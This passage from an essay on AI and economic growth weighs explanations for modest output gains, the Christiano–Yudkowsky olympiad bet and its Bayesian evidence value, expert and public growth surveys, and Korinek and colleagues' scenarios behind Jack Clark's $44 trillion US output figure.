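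The second explanation is that companies have already adopted AI where it helps, but bottlenecks elsewhere limit the result. Some bottlenecks are physical, such as the shortage of chips, and others are due to missing information. However intelligent a system is, it can't extract facts that nobody has measured, or predict a chaotic process far ahead. The gap between coding activity and releases fits this explanation well, because it appears even among people who already use the tools. But bottlenecks in the economy as a whole should make AI's share of spending shrink as its price falls, whereas total spending on AI is rising fast. The 97 per cent price cut exaggerates this puzzle, since most customers buy the newest models, whose prices have fallen much less.

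The third explanation is Yudkowsky's, that output stays near its trend until an AI can bypass the economy. The 2026 figures fit his prediction, but they fit the other two explanations equally well, so they are little reason to prefer his. His emphasis on regulation doesn't explain why most of the gain in software activity did not carry through to releases, since software is lightly regulated. His other argument, that the slow parts of a production process soon limit the effect of a breakthrough in one part, does explain it. The bottleneck explanation makes the same argument and differs from his view only over whether the limits give way before AI becomes dangerous.

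Labour's share of US business output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to ANI. Machines replacing workers would lower the share, but so would a boom in profits, and the share had been falling since long before language models.

Several other figures could separate the explanations over the next few years:

| Figure | Slow adoption | Bottlenecks | Normal growth until late |
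|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour at companies that reorganise around AI | Pulls far ahead, and other companies follow | Rises a little, then stalls | May rise, with little effect on world output |
| Gap between code written and software released | Closes with experience, even if AI stops improving | Closes only when AI can do the other steps | No firm prediction |
| Wages and prices in work AI cannot do | Change little at first | Rise sharply compared with the rest | No firm prediction |
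| World output once AI can do most computer work | Accelerates after a delay of some years | Accelerates as the last weak links disappear | Stays near trend |

The first two rows will probably be informative soonest, because researchers can collect the data company by company without waiting for world output to change. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would not be shocked if AI translation became good and widely used, but that he would be much more impressed if it let significantly more people work across language barriers and raised world output.

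The rental price of chips could give an earlier signal than any of these. Todd reasons that once AI can replace a remote office worker, companies should bid for computing power until an hour of it costs about as much as the labour it replaces. When he wrote, a widely used Nvidia chip rented for about $2 an hour, while an American office worker earned about $50 an hour. He guesses that the world's chips could then do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities, so supply would not easily keep the price down. A sustained climb from $2 towards $50 would suggest that AI had become a substitute for people, possibly years before that was visible in gross world product. The price would be less useful as a signal in the case Kokotajlo fears most, where a company or government keeps its best system to itself.

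## Forecasts, expert surveys and bets

It may take years of data on chip prices and wages to distinguish between these explanations. Forecasts offer an earlier check on whose view of AI has matched events, if people stated their probabilities in advance. Christiano and Yudkowsky did this once, for a mathematics competition.

### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed it in November 2021, and Christiano published the terms of their bet a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the olympiad could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to AI developers. Christiano put the probability of gold below 8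 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Christiano also gave less than 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. He thought silver and bronze medals were much more likely, but they did not count.

The terms of the bet were open to interpretation. The Grand Challenge required developers to make their AI open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky thought this was a foolish obstacle and said that his figure was for whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. According to a comment in Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano believed they had settled on the Grand Challenge definition when they needed something to bet on.

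In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal scores. Each company's system solved all but the last of the six problems, so Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem was correct. Neither system was open source, and one reader of Christiano's post thought the results fell short of the bet's standards. But a market on the question at Manifold, a play-money betting site, resolved as yes, and another reader reported that Christiano had confirmed it. Yudkowsky therefore won in substance, and he had rejected in advance the condition that the systems failed to meet.

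### How far one result should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds × (Yudkowsky's probability for the outcome ÷ Christiano's probability for it)

Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because Yudkowsky gave an AI gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. Christiano called this factor of two one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained by a factor of only 1.1 (92 ÷ 84). The table compares their bet with two imaginary ones. The last column shows how much evidence each bet would yield on average if Yudkowsky's probability were correct.

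| Yudkowsky | Christiano | If it happens | If it does not | Average evidence for Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 2 times towards Yudkowsky | 1.1 times towards Christiano | 0.05 bits |
| 67% | 33% | 2 times towards Yudkowsky | 2 times towards Christiano | 0.33 bits |
| 50% | 5% | 10 times towards Yudkowsky | 1.9 times towards Christiano | 1.2 bits |

The olympiad bet was a poor test by this measure. Both men expected AI to fail, so observers would have learned almost nothing from the most likely result. It would take about twenty such bets to yield one bit of information on average.

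Even the factor of two is probably too large. Christiano moved it to a footnote after a reader objected, and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much because neither man had thought about the question for long. Another reader, a former olympiad silver medallist, pointed out that a specialised program could probably have solved five of the 2015 problems without much general ability, so the probabilities depended partly on which problems the organisers chose. Yudkowsky's figure wasn't especially bold either. One reader thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 per cent, and the Manifold market stood at 40 per cent or more soon after it opened. Christiano said he would have preferred a bet where Yudkowsky's opinion was the more unusual one.

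A result can also change beliefs about AI without being much evidence of who forecasts better. Christiano announced beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. If he gave a gold medal an 8 per cent chance, then for consistency a failure should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff to about 28 per cent (0.08 × 0.50 + 0.92 × 0.28 ≈ 0.30).

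Christiano's reason for the larger change was that a gold medal would suggest takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on smooth scaling. But he also said the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. By 2025 the field was no longer neglected, and two rival companies reached gold at the same olympiad. Their results look more like an industry advancing than a lone discovery, so they are weaker evidence for a hard takeoff than Christiano had expected.

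### Why they found so few bets

They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk a surprising prediction, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky listed things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: $10 million salaries for programmers, a four-year doubling of the world economy, and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano didn't expect many such salaries, and he didn't expect a $10 trillion training run before people had already faced the dangers of AI, so only the doubling separated their views well.

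Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on economic growth, but it was hard to define what would count as a win for Yudkowsky. One option was that he would win if growth reached 50 per cent in a year, after a year of less than 10 per cent. Christiano could collect as soon as there was a boom, but Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

Agreement about the near future is a serious obstacle because the formula gives a ratio of one whenever both men assign an event the same probability. The outcome then favors neither view, however surprising it is. Yudkowsky also thought the future was hard to predict and had few confident predictions. Someone who spreads his probability widely will rarely lose badly or gain much against a rival who extends the same trends.

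### Too slow and too fast

Like Christiano, other experts have underestimated AI. Sarma and colleagues report that in the latest large survey of AI experts, the median forecast for when machines will be able to outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Such a large change in one year means the earlier forecast was a poor guide, though it doesn't show that the new date is right.

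The same survey put the full automation of labour at 2116, brought forward from 2164. That is 69 years after its date for machines that are better than people at everything. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation requires companies to deploy AI as well as developers to build it. But 69 years is a very long time for deployment, and some of the gap may come from the way respondents answer differently worded questions.

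*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. It depicted AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario, concludes that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. If that pace continued, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029, about 4.2 years after the scenario's publication in April 2025 rather than two and three-quarter years.

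*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives a grade of 58 to 66 per cent when it groups predictions into categories. When it counts each prediction separately, which its authors consider a worse method, the mean is 75 per cent and the median is 84. One large error was in the estimate of how much AI sped up research at the start of 2025. The AI Futures Project says it made this estimate before METR published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. It thinks the speedup it had assumed for early 2025 arrived towards the end of that year.

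By the time of the grading, two of the scenario's authors had longer forecasts than the scenario's. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, with about one year from there to superintelligence. Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s, with about two years. Both measure takeoff from full coding automation, which may come before broadly human-level AI, so Kokotajlo's forecast is close to Shulman's "less than a year" and Lifland's is only somewhat slower. The scenario could also be off by a third on the pace of events before takeoff and still be right about the speed of takeoff itself.

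### Faster research without a changed world

People who agree that AI will speed up AI research can still expect very different consequences. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

The survey measured progress by effective compute, which accounts for both spending on computing and improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Progress would count as tripling if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

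| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

METR concludes that seeing AI succeed at month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Nearly all of that convergence would come from superforecasters changing their forecasts, though, because the experts' median barely moves. It is odd that such strong evidence moves the experts so little, but a median of eight people's forecasts can easily be due to chance. METR calls some of the figures fragile.

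The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more, and more persistently, about AI's effects on society. Both groups thought extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year or a disaster on the scale of Covid, would be more likely if AI progress tripled in speed, but their forecasts still differed even for a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived and that AGI would change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI had arrived, and they doubted that AGI would have such a large effect on energy use, because they expected physical obstacles and human intervention.

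METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, which suggests that 8 per cent may have been too low. But the estimate covers only one company and uses a different measure, and it doesn't show which group was right on energy or disasters.

### What economists and AI experts expect

A much larger study put the question of growth directly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average. They forecast US growth overall and then under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

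- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as they do them now, and shortens years of research to months or days.

For the five years to the end of the decade, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0 per cent a year in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate one and 3.3 in the rapid one. The other groups were not far away:

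| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median is close to the 30 per cent that defines explosive growth. Even in the rapid scenario, the typical AI expert saw only a 10 per cent chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 9.3 per cent. Economists noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they also pointed to ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips.

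These answers are striking because in most of the growth models described earlier, AI that could do nearly all work would multiply growth. But the survey could have missed a boom, because most of the first period falls before AI reaches the rapid scenario's abilities and the second begins 15 years after it does. If output rose tenfold between 2030 and 2045 and growth then settled down, a respondent who foresaw this could still have given modest figures for both periods. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that showing respondents past growth rates may have anchored their answers. Only 3 per cent of the experts they contacted completed the survey.

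### Disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given a scenario | 78.7% |
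| Disagreement between economists about growth, given a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economics therefore mattered about fifty times as much as disagreement about AI, though both were small compared with plain uncertainty. A related survey by the same institute in February 2026 is consistent with this, since its respondents thought rapid progress more likely but made similar economic forecasts.

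The result partly reflects who answered. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability below 6.7 per cent, and another quarter put it above 20 per cent. That 13-point difference changes expected growth by only 0.1 percentage points if rapid progress adds 0.8 points to growth, but would change it by nearly 4 points if rapid progress brought growth of 30 per cent. Disagreement about how soon AI will arrive therefore has little effect on the growth forecasts of people who expect its effects to be small. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 per cent when they pooled the forecasts, which limits the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth. Respondents may have pictured different machines in the rapid scenario, since many assumed that robots would lag behind software.

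### Anthropic's extreme scenario

On 17 October 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told finance officials at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) puts output in 2026 at just over $30 trillion, so this would be an increase of almost 50 per cent. Clark said that the figure "sounds very outlandish" and that it assumed AI would keep improving.

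The figure comes from one of three scenarios in a model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The dollar amounts, at 2025 prices, are from Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*:

| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% higher |
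| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32% higher |

AI accounts for about $11 trillion of the figure in the extreme scenario, and ordinary growth accounts for the rest of the increase. In that scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities, so Clark's $44 trillion is not a forecast by Anthropic.

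Even this scenario falls short of Christiano's tests. At 15 per cent a year, output takes five years to double, which is longer than his four-year threshold. If the United States grew by 15 per cent and every other country by 3 per cent, world output would grow by about 6 per cent, which is below his threshold of 10 per cent.

But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and most of the feedback between research and automation, both of which could make growth much faster. Korinek and colleagues say that it can't produce explosive growth driven by research, and that it probably underestimates AI's effect through new ideas. Its 15 per cent figure comes almost entirely from using AI for existing cognitive tasks. That figure is not an upper limit or evidence about Shulman's feedback loop.

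### The missing step between ability and growth

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. When they put the median answers into their model, output in 2030 was about 8 per cent higher than it would be without AI, or roughly two extra percentage points of growth a year over four years. But when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4 per cent, about the same as today.

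The two samples differ, but the contrast suggests that people do not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy. When asked about growth, they start from past growth and tend to leave out a change that has no precedent in the data. Questions about AI lead them to start from AI instead, and they often overlook everything that delays or weakens a technology's effect after it works. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anton Korinek says that AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it".

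Forecasters who extended past growth trends have done well so far, since US growth has stayed close to what every group in Karger's survey expected. Many who relied on their intuitions about what machines couldn't yet do have had to revise them, as Christiano did over the olympiad. However, a good record on growth up to 2026 is little help in predicting growth after AI can do most cognitive work. Anthropic's three scenarios show much the same growth so far, and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027.
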